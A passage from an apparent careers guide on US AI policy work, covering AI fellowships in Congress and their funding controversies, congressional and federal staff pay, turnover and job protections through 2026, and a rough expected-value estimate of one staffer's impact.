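The terms for the 2027 cohorts come from TechCongress (2026) and Horizon's call for applicants, which Binghamton University reproduced in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

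| Level | Usual experience | Pay, annual rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress fellow | 2 to 6 years | $78,000 | 10 months |
| TechCongress senior fellow | 8 years or more | $100,600 | 12 months |
| Horizon junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Horizon fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months, renewable |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months, renewable |

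Horizon's standard pay was $105,000 in 2023 and $113,000 for the 2026 cohort, and it adds $17,000 a year for benefits. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said very high pay would attract people who wouldn't later work for a government salary. That reasoning is harder to apply to Horizon's new senior level, which pays more than the $169,279 the White House budget office offered for the job of leading its team on AI policy for agencies.

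The two programs also require different commitments. TechCongress fellows move to Washington in January and train for three weeks before looking for an office to host them. Horizon trains its fellows part-time and remotely from January to March, so they can keep their jobs until they have a host. They start their placements in the summer, almost a year after applying.

Scientists can also apply to older programs. The American Physical Society, for example, offered $88,992 for a year working in Congress, starting in September 2026, according to the University of Illinois' *Now Open*. Applicants needed a PhD in physics or a related field, or a master's degree and three years of work experience.

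Neither Horizon's call nor TechCongress's application pages give the number of applicants, so a reader can't work out the odds of getting in. Someone who needs a job within a year should apply for ordinary posts at the same time.

### What the placement and retention rates show

Horizon reports that nearly 100 percent of its fellows find a host. TechCongress says in its *Application & Fellowship Resources* that none of its fellows has ever failed to find one. The hard part for an applicant is therefore getting into the program.

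The share of fellows who stay after their fellowships depends on how staying is defined. Horizon says over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time roles "in policy and government," but that figure doesn't show how many work for the government. An earlier profile, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the share who stayed in policy and public service at 100 percent.

TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. Its retention rate is therefore about 33 percent if only government jobs count, or nearly 100 percent if policy-related jobs elsewhere, including at technology companies, count too.

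None of these rates measures influence, or even how much the programs change people's careers. Both programs select capable people who want to work in policy, many of whom would have found policy jobs without a fellowship. A fair test would compare the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of applicants who narrowly got one. TechCongress takes only about 15 fellows a year, so the test would have to combine many cohorts to be informative.

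Offices also have little reason to turn away a fellow who costs them nothing, since a House member has a fixed budget and about 15 staff. Hiring the fellow afterwards is a stricter test of the fellow's value, because the office could have spent the salary on someone else. TechCongress still does fairly well by that test, with 35 of more than 130 fellows, or about 27 percent, becoming congressional staff. Five came from the 2025 cohort, including a policy adviser on AI to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, and an export controls specialist at the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

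These hires show that offices valued the fellows' work, but not that the fellows changed a policy. An office might keep an engineer who writes good letters and learns quickly, regardless of what happens to its AI bills.

### What fellows do once they arrive

For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten current and former fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them. The interviewees mostly described work that was quick and didn't need a vote in Congress.

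| Kind of work | Fellows who described it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 |
| Preparing for hearings | 6 |
| Meetings with visitors to the office | 5 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Amendments | 1 |

Fellows' technical knowledge was particularly useful in meetings, because they could tell when a lobbyist's claims about a product were wrong. Fellows also achieved things that would not appear in a list of new laws. In the first month, one noticed that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required. Another phoned offices that were promoting technology proposals the fellow thought were misguided, and persuaded some of them to stop.

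Fellows also became useful faster than their inexperience might suggest. Fellows and supervisors said a newcomer could take on real responsibility in a month or two. When one fellow's closest colleague left, the fellow covered the job until the office found a replacement. But a fellow in another office admitted that they had probably created more work than they saved at the start.

Shorr's evaluation, done for TechCongress, can't establish how good the fellows were. Shorr says it didn't judge performance or look for weaknesses as a typical evaluation would. Suggestions for improving the program went into a separate, confidential report. Five of the ten fellows were still in their fellowships, and Shorr spoke to no offices that had declined to take a fellow.

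Some interviews still raise doubts about relying on technical skill. A fellow with policy experience credited their success more to being an activist than to being an engineer. One supervisor's office kept fellows away from politically charged subjects. In 2018 most technology issues seemed fairly nonpartisan, but an office with that policy today might well keep a fellow out of a dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

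### The laws and reports the programs credit to fellows

TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed during their term, and that it judges success more by what they learn. But in its public list of achievements, it credits fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, the 2021 law that bars most imports from China's Xinjiang region.

Judging by the congressional record, "driving" seems too strong a word. The House had passed an earlier version of the bill by 406 votes to 3 in September 2020. In December 2021 the final bill passed the House by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent. Neither lead sponsor, Representative Jim McGovern or Senator Marco Rubio, is on TechCongress's list of offices where fellows have served. The list does include Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where a fellow could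 have helped settle the differences between the two chambers' versions. The record names sponsors but not aides, so it doesn't show whether a fellow did.

TechCongress says a fellow helped draft the House antitrust subcommittee's report on the large technology companies. This more modest claim holds up better, since it fits the account of the investigation given by Anna Lenhart, the TechCongress fellow there in 2020. However, the main bills that followed the report failed.

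Horizon's fellows have worked on subjects of interest to people worried about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes two Horizon profiles that mention export controls. One fellow supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether the controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Both later received offers to stay in government.

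The Examiner also points to the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in August 2025 after hosting a Horizon fellow. Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defense authorization bill, but Congress left it out of the final act that December, so the provision did not become law, whatever the fellow's role.

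### The 2023 reporting on Open Philanthropy

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

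The fellows received the money through Horizon. Open Philanthropy set up the fellowship as a trial and provided almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022. Open Philanthropy's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures, another of their organizations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

Critics saw a conflict of interest because the fellows' funder had a stake in AI policy. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later told the Examiner that the AI industry was putting its own people into Congress to write the rules.

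Open Philanthropy takes the long-term dangers of advanced AI very seriously. Some of Politico's sources also feared that the fellows it funded would focus Congress on those dangers and away from rules on present harms, which would restrict technology companies sooner.

Stretton's description isn't quite accurate, because the money came from a foundation and its donors, not from AI companies. But a donor's investments can still create a conflict of interest. A rule that hurts Anthropic's rivals could make Moskovitz's stake more valuable, whatever the reason for the gift.

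### Horizon's reply

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and lets the host direct each fellow's work. It also refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to get particular policies adopted. In the Chronicle interview, Zwetsloot described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as hands-off from the beginning and said Horizon now has to raise money from a wide range of sources. Its other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

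There is some evidence for this. Horizon's early fellows worked on auditing AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa and a government program that gave out free COVID tests and masks. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. By November 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Examiner.

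A program can end up with a group that leans one way even if it doesn't screen for beliefs, because people mostly apply to programs they hear about. An effective altruism job board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks," though university career offices advertise it too, which broadens the pool. Still, a funder that wants more people in government who worry about AI catastrophe can get them by paying for AI fellowships and letting interested people apply, without giving any of them instructions.

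If hosts decide what fellows work on and recommend, as Horizon says in its defense, then someone who takes a fellowship to reduce AI risk has limited room to do so. The more freedom fellows have, the more reason critics have to care who pays them. A fellow probably has about as much freedom as a regular aide, which varies enormously between offices.

The critics haven't shown that the fellows had much influence either. Fortune's account of the Politico report describes where the fellows worked and who funded them, but doesn't identify any provision they changed. Advocates of fellowships count placements as success and critics count them as capture, but the placements alone don't show what would have been different without the fellows.

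### Technology companies and the AAAS fellows

Companies have also paid more directly for congressional expertise on AI. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft and Google were among the companies supporting fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relays the concern that companies could influence rules affecting their own products.

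This is a plainer financial conflict than Horizon's, because Microsoft and Google sell AI and would gain from weaker rules, while donors who fear AI catastrophe would often want rules that cost the companies money. AAAS has run congressional fellowships in many fields of science for decades, so offices are used to its fellows and may not think of them as company representatives, which could make any influence harder to notice.

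The two cases also weaken the idea that outside funding pushes policy in a single direction. A Senate committee could have one fellow funded by a group worried about an AI catastrophe and another funded by a cloud computing company. Its members would hear both views, but would be less likely to hear from groups that can't afford to sponsor a fellow.

### The ethics rules

Fellows in Congress must follow most of the same conduct rules as staff. TechCongress says these include the House code of conduct, limits on gifts, a ban on soliciting gifts, and limits on payment for speeches and articles. Its fellows must also sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, which covers past and planned work, board seats, consulting, other sources of money, and the finances of a partner or dependents. Some fellows may also have to file a public financial disclosure.

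The House Ethics Manual, to which TechCongress refers its fellows, also tells offices not to assign work that benefits the sponsoring organization, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. This would clearly rule out drafting a grant for the sponsor, but it is much less clear whether work on an AI safety bill "benefits" a nonprofit whose donors care about AI safety.

In agencies, many fellows serve under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and certain nonprofits lend people to the government while still paying them. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's, so a fellow who owned Anthropic shares would usually have to stay out of a decision about Anthropic. But the law doesn't normally cover the interests of the employer's donors, so a fellow could take part in that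 decision even if an Anthropic investor had given money to their nonprofit.

It is also hard to find out how many borrowed staff there are, because agencies don't have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four agencies for records of the people they had hired or borrowed to carry out President Biden's order on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* argues that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks with only 150 new AI hires, and so had probably relied on outside staff. The announcement gives no example of a fellow changing a rule to suit a donor, but its complaint about secrecy is stronger, since a public register would cost little and let people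 check.

Ben Buchanan, one of the main architects of the 2022 chip controls, joined the Biden White House from Georgetown University under the same act. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The Examiner stresses that Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to Buchanan's research center at Georgetown and that Anthropic later supported the controls. But Buchanan published the argument for restricting China's computing power in August 2020, before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. The investment therefore can't explain his view, though Open Philanthropy's grants probably helped him develop and publicize it. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

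### What has changed by 2026

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The same year, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit from the shares himself, but his charity would have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

Much of the criticism now comes from conservatives. In 2023 many critics feared that concern about catastrophe would distract Congress from present harms. Cruz and the Examiner have focused instead on liberal donors, the Biden administration and policies that Anthropic supports. A fellow who wants to work for Republicans may face more questions about links to effective altruism than about links to OpenAI.

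Both parties still take fellows. In 2026 Horizon began recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security (Opportunity Desk). The administration would have little reason to host them if it distrusted the program completely. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains people who already work in Congress or the administration.

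The best solution to the conflict-of-interest problem would be for Congress to pay for the expertise itself. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that he thinks private fellowships do some good, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for "brain power" when it could hire the same people. Representative Nathaniel Moran is about to do that with his own AI fellow. Most offices still have to choose between an outside-funded fellow and no AI specialist, so applicants should expect questions about who pays them. They can prepare by finding out who funds the program, telling the host about any ties to AI companies or advocacy groups before accepting, and asking which subjects they should avoid.

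## Pay, turnover and job security

Fellowships usually last about a year, and many regular congressional staff don't stay in a post much longer. Short stays limit their influence, which tends to grow with experience. Members of Congress get more done when they keep a veteran aide, and agencies prefer to assign rulemaking to officials who have worked on the subject before. Civil servants used to have far more job security than congressional aides, but that advantage has shrunk since 2025, particularly for new recruits and people in policy posts.

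### Pay and length of service in Congress

Average pay in House members' offices was just under $45,000 a year between 2016 and 2022, according to Kao and Ji's payroll records. Pay has risen a good deal since then. The 2025 figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026), and the lengths of service come from an older Congressional Research Service count covering 2006 to 2016.

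| Post in a House member's office | Median pay, 2025 (in 2026 dollars) | Median time in post | Share in post five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | $61,643 | 0.9 years | 8.5% |
| Legislative correspondent | $62,921 | 0.8 years | 1.6% |
| Legislative assistant | $80,110 | 1.2 years | 5.0% |
| Legislative director | $122,657 | 1.7 years | 11.7% |
| Chief of staff | $190,046 | 2.8 years | 29.5% |

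A newcomer will probably earn less than these medians, which cover only people who held the same job for all of 2025 and leave out the offices of first-term members. After inflation, the median staff assistant earned 34 percent more in 2025 than in 2016, and the median legislative assistant 18 percent more. Legislative assistants in the 2025 sample earned from $60,000 to about $90,000. Omar Awan, who spent more than 22 years in the House's administrative office, told appropriators that offices have no reliable benchmark for setting pay and that they lose training time and expertise when turnover is high (*Testimony of Omar Awan*, 2026).

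Committees pay better. The median professional staff member on a House committee earned $129,509 in 2025, and the median counsel earned $149,718, according to the Congressional Research Service. The median for people with the title "minority professional staff member" was $103,657. The samples are small, and the minority figure fell 22 percent in a single year, so the true gap between the parties' staff could be much narrower.

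The lengths of service make turnover look somewhat worse than it is, because they cover people who were still in the post, many of whom stayed longer, and because a promotion restarts the count. But Kao and Ji's newer records also show short stays, averaging 1.3 years in a job title and just over two years working in Congress. Each Congress lasts two years, so a typical aide who helps write an AI bill will have left before its sponsors get far with a second attempt in the next Congress.

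Staff leave partly because offices have little room to promote them. A House member can employ at most 18 permanent full-time staff on a fixed budget, so a legislative correspondent may have to wait for a legislative assistant to leave before being promoted. Higher pay has reduced turnover only a little. In 2022 the House raised office budgets by 21 percent and introduced a minimum salary of $45,000. Retention improved by 8 percent, but turnover was still the second worst since at least 2001, according to LegiStorm's *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*.

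Turnover also differs between the parties. LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review* reports that turnover in 2025 was nearly 75 percent higher in Republican House offices than in Democratic ones. In 2022, it was 8 percent higher in Democratic offices. The party with more turnover held the majority both times, but two years are too few to show that being in the majority raises turnover.

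House members' offices have been cutting entry-level jobs, which makes it harder to get in despite high turnover. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* counts 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in these offices in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025, a fall of 16 percent. Over the same period, the offices took on far more interns, who have been paid from a separate fund since 2019. More than 5,750 people interned in members' offices in 2025.

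If people hold the entry-level jobs for 1.3 years on average, about 1,200 of them open up each year, or roughly one for every five interns. Some interns don't want to stay and some openings go to outsiders, so this ratio is only a rough guide to an intern's odds of getting one. Awan found that 13 percent of House interns since 2009 had stayed or come back. Someone with a graduate degree or technical experience who can start as a legislative assistant avoids most of this competition.

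### What the 2026 election does to staff jobs

A congressional aide's job normally ends when the member leaves office, however good the aide is. The Senate can keep a departing senator's staff on the payroll for up to 60 days while they look for work. A new member may keep some of the old staff, particularly those who handle constituents' problems, but is less likely to after beating the previous member.

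Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027, according to KSL's *Congress returns to a changed Washington after GOP's election wipeout*. They gained more than two dozen House seats. At about 15 staff per member, at least 360 personal-office jobs will move from Republican to Democratic offices.

Retirements add to the turnover. Brookings' *House retirement wave signals deep institutional frustration* (2026) counted 56 House members stepping down, the most in over three decades. Their offices probably employ about 850 people, who need new jobs even where the same party keeps the seat. The number of personal-office jobs barely changes, because each new member hires a staff of about the same size.

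Committee posts depend even more on which party wins. Under a 1946 law, committees were supposed to hire professional staff without regard to party. In 1970, according to Lenhart, Congress reserved a share of these posts for the minority party. The chair and the senior minority member now each hire their own staff. In the House, the majority usually gets about two-thirds of the staff money. If the committees still have about 1,170 staff, as in 2023, roughly 390 posts will pass from Republicans to Democrats. The shift in the Senate will probably be smaller, because the parties' shares there are usually closer to equal.

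A Republican who has become a committee's AI expert may therefore lose the job in January even if both parties value the work. Democrats who served in the minority are well placed to get the new majority posts because they already know the members and the subjects. They leave vacancies when they move up, as do personal-office aides who move to committees. A newcomer's best chance is probably in those personal offices. Republican offices will still hire, but many experienced people will be competing for fewer places. The AI fellow whom Nathaniel Moran plans to hire would also start in the minority.

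Most of the prominent hiring so far isn't for AI work. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee advertised for counsel and professional staff the day after the election, according to Raw Story's *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout* (2026). *Now hiring* (Macagnone, 2026) describes demand for lawyers who can investigate the Trump administration. One lawyer in the article expects committees to investigate private companies too. If any of them are AI companies, an AI specialist could be useful.

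Budgets could also limit hiring. The House spent $13.1 million on the Judiciary Committee in 2025, and by mid-November House members had not decided how much committees would get in the new Congress. Lenhart points out that Hakeem Jeffries, likely the next Speaker, did not include rebuilding committee staff in a published list of priorities.

Newcomers will also compete with people who have worked in the agencies. Newhouse (2026), in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*, reports that lawmakers and experts on Congress think former officials would improve oversight and help programs work better. A former export control official would be hard to beat for a job overseeing export controls. For a general post in a new member's office, an applicant who knows the district may do just as well as a former official.

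### Pay and promotion in the agencies

Pay in the civil service is more predictable. On the General Schedule in Washington in 2026, a college graduate hired at grade 7 starts at about $57,700, and someone with a master's degree hired at grade 9 starts at about $70,600. Experienced policy analysts and technical specialists are often in grades 12 and 13, which start at about $102,400 and $121,800. Grade 15, the highest, starts at $169,279. NIST, which houses CAISI, uses broad pay bands instead of grades.

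A legislative director and an official at the start of grade 13 earn about the same. Congressional staff pay has been catching up. After inflation, General Schedule pay in Washington fell by 2 percent between 2021 and 2025, while the median legislative assistant's pay rose by 11 percent. AI companies pay engineers far more than Congress or an agency does, so the difference between the two will matter less to an engineer than the pay cut from joining either.

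Promotion takes longer in an agency. Officials have traditionally needed a year in each grade before moving to the next, and those on professional tracks usually skip grade 10. Someone who starts at grade 9 therefore needs at least five years to reach grade 15. Most take much longer because automatic promotion often stops at grade 12 or 13, after which they must compete for a vacancy.

Career officials have had much stronger job protection than congressional aides. After probation, which usually lasts one or two years, an agency needs a documented reason to fire an official, such as misconduct or poor work. The official gets notice, a chance to reply and a right of appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency. But agencies could always abolish posts, and the newest staff generally went first. A new administration could also change the work officials did, as happened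 at CAISI.

### The workforce cuts of 2025

More than 389,000 people left the federal government in 2025, some fired and others under pressure, according to Sullivan (2026) in the New York Times article *Embattled Federal Employees Look to a Democratic Congress for a Lifeline*. Sullivan puts the cut since Trump's return at 17 percent of the workforce, while Talking Points Memo's *House Dems Ready a Plan to Undo DOGE’s Damage* puts it at nearly 20 percent. The White House says the government is now leaner and more efficient, which current and former employees dispute.

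Recent recruits were especially easy to fire because probationers have few appeal rights. A district court found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wrongfully fired 25,000 of them soon after Trump took office. In August 2026 the government asked an appeals court to reverse that finding, arguing that the workers were "simply out of luck," according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. Under an order Trump signed in April 2025, a probationer's job now ends automatically unless the agency certifies that it should continue, so a newcomer needs a supervisor who will argue for keeping them.

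The effect of the cuts on the government's AI work is much less clear. Sullivan lists Agriculture, Health and Human Services, Interior and Treasury among the hardest-hit departments, but not Commerce or Defense, which do more of the AI work. Still, AI offices are small enough for a few departures to matter, and the export control staff at Commerce did lose specialists.

Many of the people the Biden administration recruited for AI work in 2023 and 2024 would still have been on probation in early 2025. There is no public count of how many of them lost their jobs. Even a full count would not show whether the people who left were the ones who knew how to test a model or set a chip threshold, which is the most useful thing to know.

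Most agencies could not replace everyone who left, because in February 2025 Trump told them to hire no more than one person for every four departures. But in December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, which aims to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies, mostly people early in their careers. These posts offer a quick way into government, but they last only two years.

Former officials may also want their jobs back. *Here's how the Trump administration may face pushback from a Democrat-controlled Congress* (Heckman, 2026) links to an exit survey in which 87 percent of respondents whom agencies had laid off or removed said they would or might consider returning. Some who said they might will have found better-paid work by the time they get an offer, but the rest would have experience that few newcomers can match.

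### Schedule Policy/Career

On June 3, 2026, Trump signed an order moving about 8,000 career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that people in these posts lose most civil service protections and that agencies had one week to reclassify the posts. An official in the new category who does the job well and breaks no rules can still have little recourse if an appointee wants someone else.

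Trump first tried this in October 2020 under the name Schedule F, and Biden canceled it before it had much effect. Trump revived the plan in January 2025. OPM proposed a rule that April and completed it in early 2026. It estimated in the proposal that about 50,000 posts would eventually move. The 8,000 posts are less than half a percent of the federal workforce, but the rule allows a president to add many more.

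The legal basis is an exception in civil service law for posts that determine, make or advocate policy. Unions and other groups have sued, arguing that Congress meant the exception for political appointees. OPM argues that the exception also covers career officials who help make policy. It says agencies will still hire these officials on merit and may not demand personal loyalty to the president.

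The administration also claims, more broadly, that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, lets it fire career officials whatever the statutes say. The courts had not settled this by late 2026. In June, the full federal appeals court that hears civil service cases took the rare step of agreeing to hear a challenge to such firings (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, Jesse Furman, a district judge in New York, rejected the administration's argument in another case (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). If the administration eventually wins, officials outside the new category could lose much of their protection too.

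Democrats in Congress want to reverse the workforce cuts, but Sullivan notes that they have limited power to do so while Trump is president. A bill to restore protections would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. They could try to add limits to a spending bill he wants. Otherwise the category's future depends on the courts and the 2028 election, since the next president could cancel the order as Biden did.

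### Whether weaker protection helps or harms

Supporters of the change argue that voters choose a president partly for the policies the president promises, and that officials who write rules can delay or weaken those policies. If removing such an official takes months of paperwork and appeals, managers may put up with obstruction or poor work. The first Trump administration's appointees made this complaint about career staff at the Education Department.

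Opponents worry that officials without job protection will stop reporting unwelcome findings. Suppose a CAISI tester finds that a new model can help attackers break into power stations, just as the White House wants to praise the company that made it. A tester with job protection can put the finding in writing, because doing so isn't sufficient grounds to fire them. Without that protection, the tester may soften the report or leave the worst result for someone else to raise. An appointee who would have wanted to know about the danger may then never hear of it, and so can't act on it.

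The evidence for both arguments is thin. Low morale seems to explain why the procurement officers studied by Spenkuch and colleagues did slightly worse under presidents from the other party, and making officials easier to fire could well lower morale further. On the other side, Kao and Ji cite research by Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu, who found that shielding officials from party politics made them more productive. Aneja and Xu studied American post offices in the late nineteenth century, where politicians had been handing out jobs to supporters. Schedule Policy/Career keeps merit hiring, at least formally, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

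Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, Government Executive reports, and a nonprofit has warned of "generational damage." The new category came too late to cause most of this loss of expertise, but weaker job protection could make those people harder to replace, because job security was one of the few things an agency could offer an engineer that a company couldn't.

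### What this changes for a newcomer

If supporters are right, an agency will carry out its leaders' wishes faster, and a recruit who shares those wishes could get more done. Someone worried about AI would do well under a president who wanted strict testing but badly under one who wanted none. Each new president would have the same power, so officials should expect more of their colleagues to leave after an election, which would make career officials a little more like congressional staff.

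If opponents are right, newcomers would find it easier to rise but harder to learn the job. An agency that has lost its senior people may give a second-year analyst work that once went to someone with ten years' experience. The analyst would have fewer colleagues to catch mistakes and less protection when the analysis was unwelcome. This could still be a good opportunity for an engineer who already understands AI models and mainly needs to learn procedure, but it would be a poor one for a graduate who needs training in both.

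Few entry-level jobs are likely to be among the 8,000 posts, so probation is the more immediate risk for most recruits. The new category matters more later in a career, because a president is most likely to include the posts with the most influence over AI policy. An official might spend ten years reaching such a post and then lose it after a change of administration. Before accepting a job, candidates can ask whether it is in Schedule Policy/Career, how long probation lasts, and how many people have left the office in the past year.

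## Estimating the difference one person makes

Someone who may spend ten years reaching an influential post needs a rough idea of how much difference they could make there. 80,000 Hours heard about several occasions when one staffer on an appropriations committee raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior government employee told 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million for excellent government programs does about as much good as $50 million for similar programs outside government.

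80,000 Hours compares this with program officers at foundations, who can influence up to $10 million to $20 million a year, and with the most successful quantitative traders, who earn around $10 million a year and could donate much of it. But it compares single successes with annual amounts, and it doesn't account for the chance of getting any of the jobs.

### Where the $100 million comes from

The review is based on a handful of conversations. It doesn't name an agency, program or year for any of the $100 million cases, so nobody can look them up. The staffers held committee posts that most aides never reach, and people remember the year they moved $100 million better than the years they moved nothing. The cases also include cuts, while the official's $50 million figure applies only to increases for very good programs.

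*Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, summarizes talks by about a dozen policy professionals. One had plausibly secured billions of dollars for an important cause within a few months. Another, after several years in the executive branch, counted about six moments that would each have justified the career. The post acknowledges that its author was more likely to hear of people with unusual successes, but argues that this matters less for the first speaker, because the author learned of that success only after sending the invitation. That is a fair reply, but organizers still tend to invite people with impressive careers. The speakers generally agreed that most of their work added little to what would have happened without them.

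People also tend to overestimate their part in joint work. In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley studied coauthors of academic articles and teams of MBA students. Members' claimed shares of the work routinely added up to more than 100 percent, and larger groups overclaimed more. In some teams of eight or more, the total exceeded 140 percent, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40*. If everyone who worked on a budget increase overclaimed that much, a staffer who claimed credit for $100 million of it would be responsible for about $71 million.

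Two staffers can also both be right in claiming credit for the same money. Suppose a $100 million spending increase needed the efforts of one staffer in the House and another in the Senate. Each can honestly say that the increase depended on them, so their claims add up to $200 million. Adding up such claims across many staffers will therefore overstate what they achieved together.

### The calculation

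To estimate what the path is worth to someone deciding now, multiply the value of a success by the chance of reaching the post and by the share of the success that depends on that person, then subtract the harm:

E = M × v × p × d × (1 − 2h)

- M is the money the person moves in the post. The starting value is $100 million, or one success over a career.
- v is the value of a government dollar compared with a dollar for similar programs outside government. The official's view makes it 0.5.
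- p is the chance of reaching the post, assumed to be 10 percent.
- d is the difference from the next-best candidate, meaning the share of the result that the other person would not have achieved. The assumption is 20 percent.
- h is the share of moves that do as much harm as the others do good, assumed to be 15 percent. Each harmful move also cancels out a good one, so h counts twice.

Adjusting for the official's view reduces the estimate from $100 million to $50 million. Multiplying by the 10 percent chance gives $5 million, and multiplying that by the 20 percent difference gives $1 million. Allowing for harm reduces the estimate to $0.7 million.

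An engineer who stayed in industry and gave $50,000 a year to good programs would match that in 14 years. But the calculation covers only budgets. 80,000 Hours thinks staff on authorizing committees have less influence over an agency's money and more over what the agency does with it, which could easily matter more for AI.

The 10 percent is probably too high, because it matches 80,000 Hours' earlier guess at a typical entrant's chance of reaching any senior post, and appropriations committees have few posts.

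The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. The low and high values are also assumptions.

| Input | Low | Start | High | Estimate at low value | Estimate at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved | $20 million | $100 million | $500 million | $0.14 million | $3.5 million |
| Value of a government dollar | $0.05 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.07 million | $1.4 million |
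| Chance of reaching the post | 2% | 10% | 30% | $0.14 million | $2.1 million |
| Difference from next candidate | 1% | 20% | 80% | $0.04 million | $2.8 million |
| Share of moves doing equal harm | 5% | 15% | 50% | $0.9 million | $0 |

The estimate depends most on how much the person's impact would differ from the next candidate's. The plausible range for that difference is so wide that it changes the estimate by a factor of 80. The estimate changes little if 5 or 15 percent of the moves do harm, but it turns negative if more than half do, or if the next candidate would have done better.

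Combining the inputs widens the range. The result is $140 with harm at 15 percent and the other four inputs at their low values, and $108 million with harm at 5 percent and the other four at their high values. Neither is a sensible forecast, but a calculation with such a wide range can't establish that the career is a good choice. It is more useful for deciding what to find out before accepting a job.

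For AI, the money moved is likely to be much less than $100 million. A staffer who doubled CAISI's $10 million budget for a year would move only $10 million, which would cut the estimate from $0.7 million to $0.07 million. The estimate would return to $0.7 million only if each extra dollar for CAISI did as much good as $5 spent outside government. Someone who thinks testing advanced models is vital and badly underfunded might believe that.

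### Dividing up the 40 percent

Dividing the House payroll research's estimate for all staff by the number of aides doesn't measure one person's influence. Kao and Ji attribute about 40 percent of the gap in bills between more and less productive offices to staff. The average office in their full sample has about 13 staff, so the division gives about 3 percent per aide. A simple example shows why that figure doesn't measure an aide's influence.

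Suppose a busy office produces 20 bills a quarter and a quiet one produces 10. One gifted aide adds 4 of the busy office's bills, and no other aide in either office adds any. Staff then account for 4 of the 10 extra bills, or 40 percent. Dividing those 4 bills among 13 aides credits each with about 0.3, which is far too low for the gifted aide and too high for the other 12.

If the quiet office then hired an equally gifted aide, the staff share would fall to zero, even though the first aide would still add 4 bills a quarter.

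Kao and Ji estimate how much a person adds to an office. Even with a correct figure for one aide, a job applicant would still need to know how much more they would add than whoever else the office would hire.

### When the next candidate would do the same

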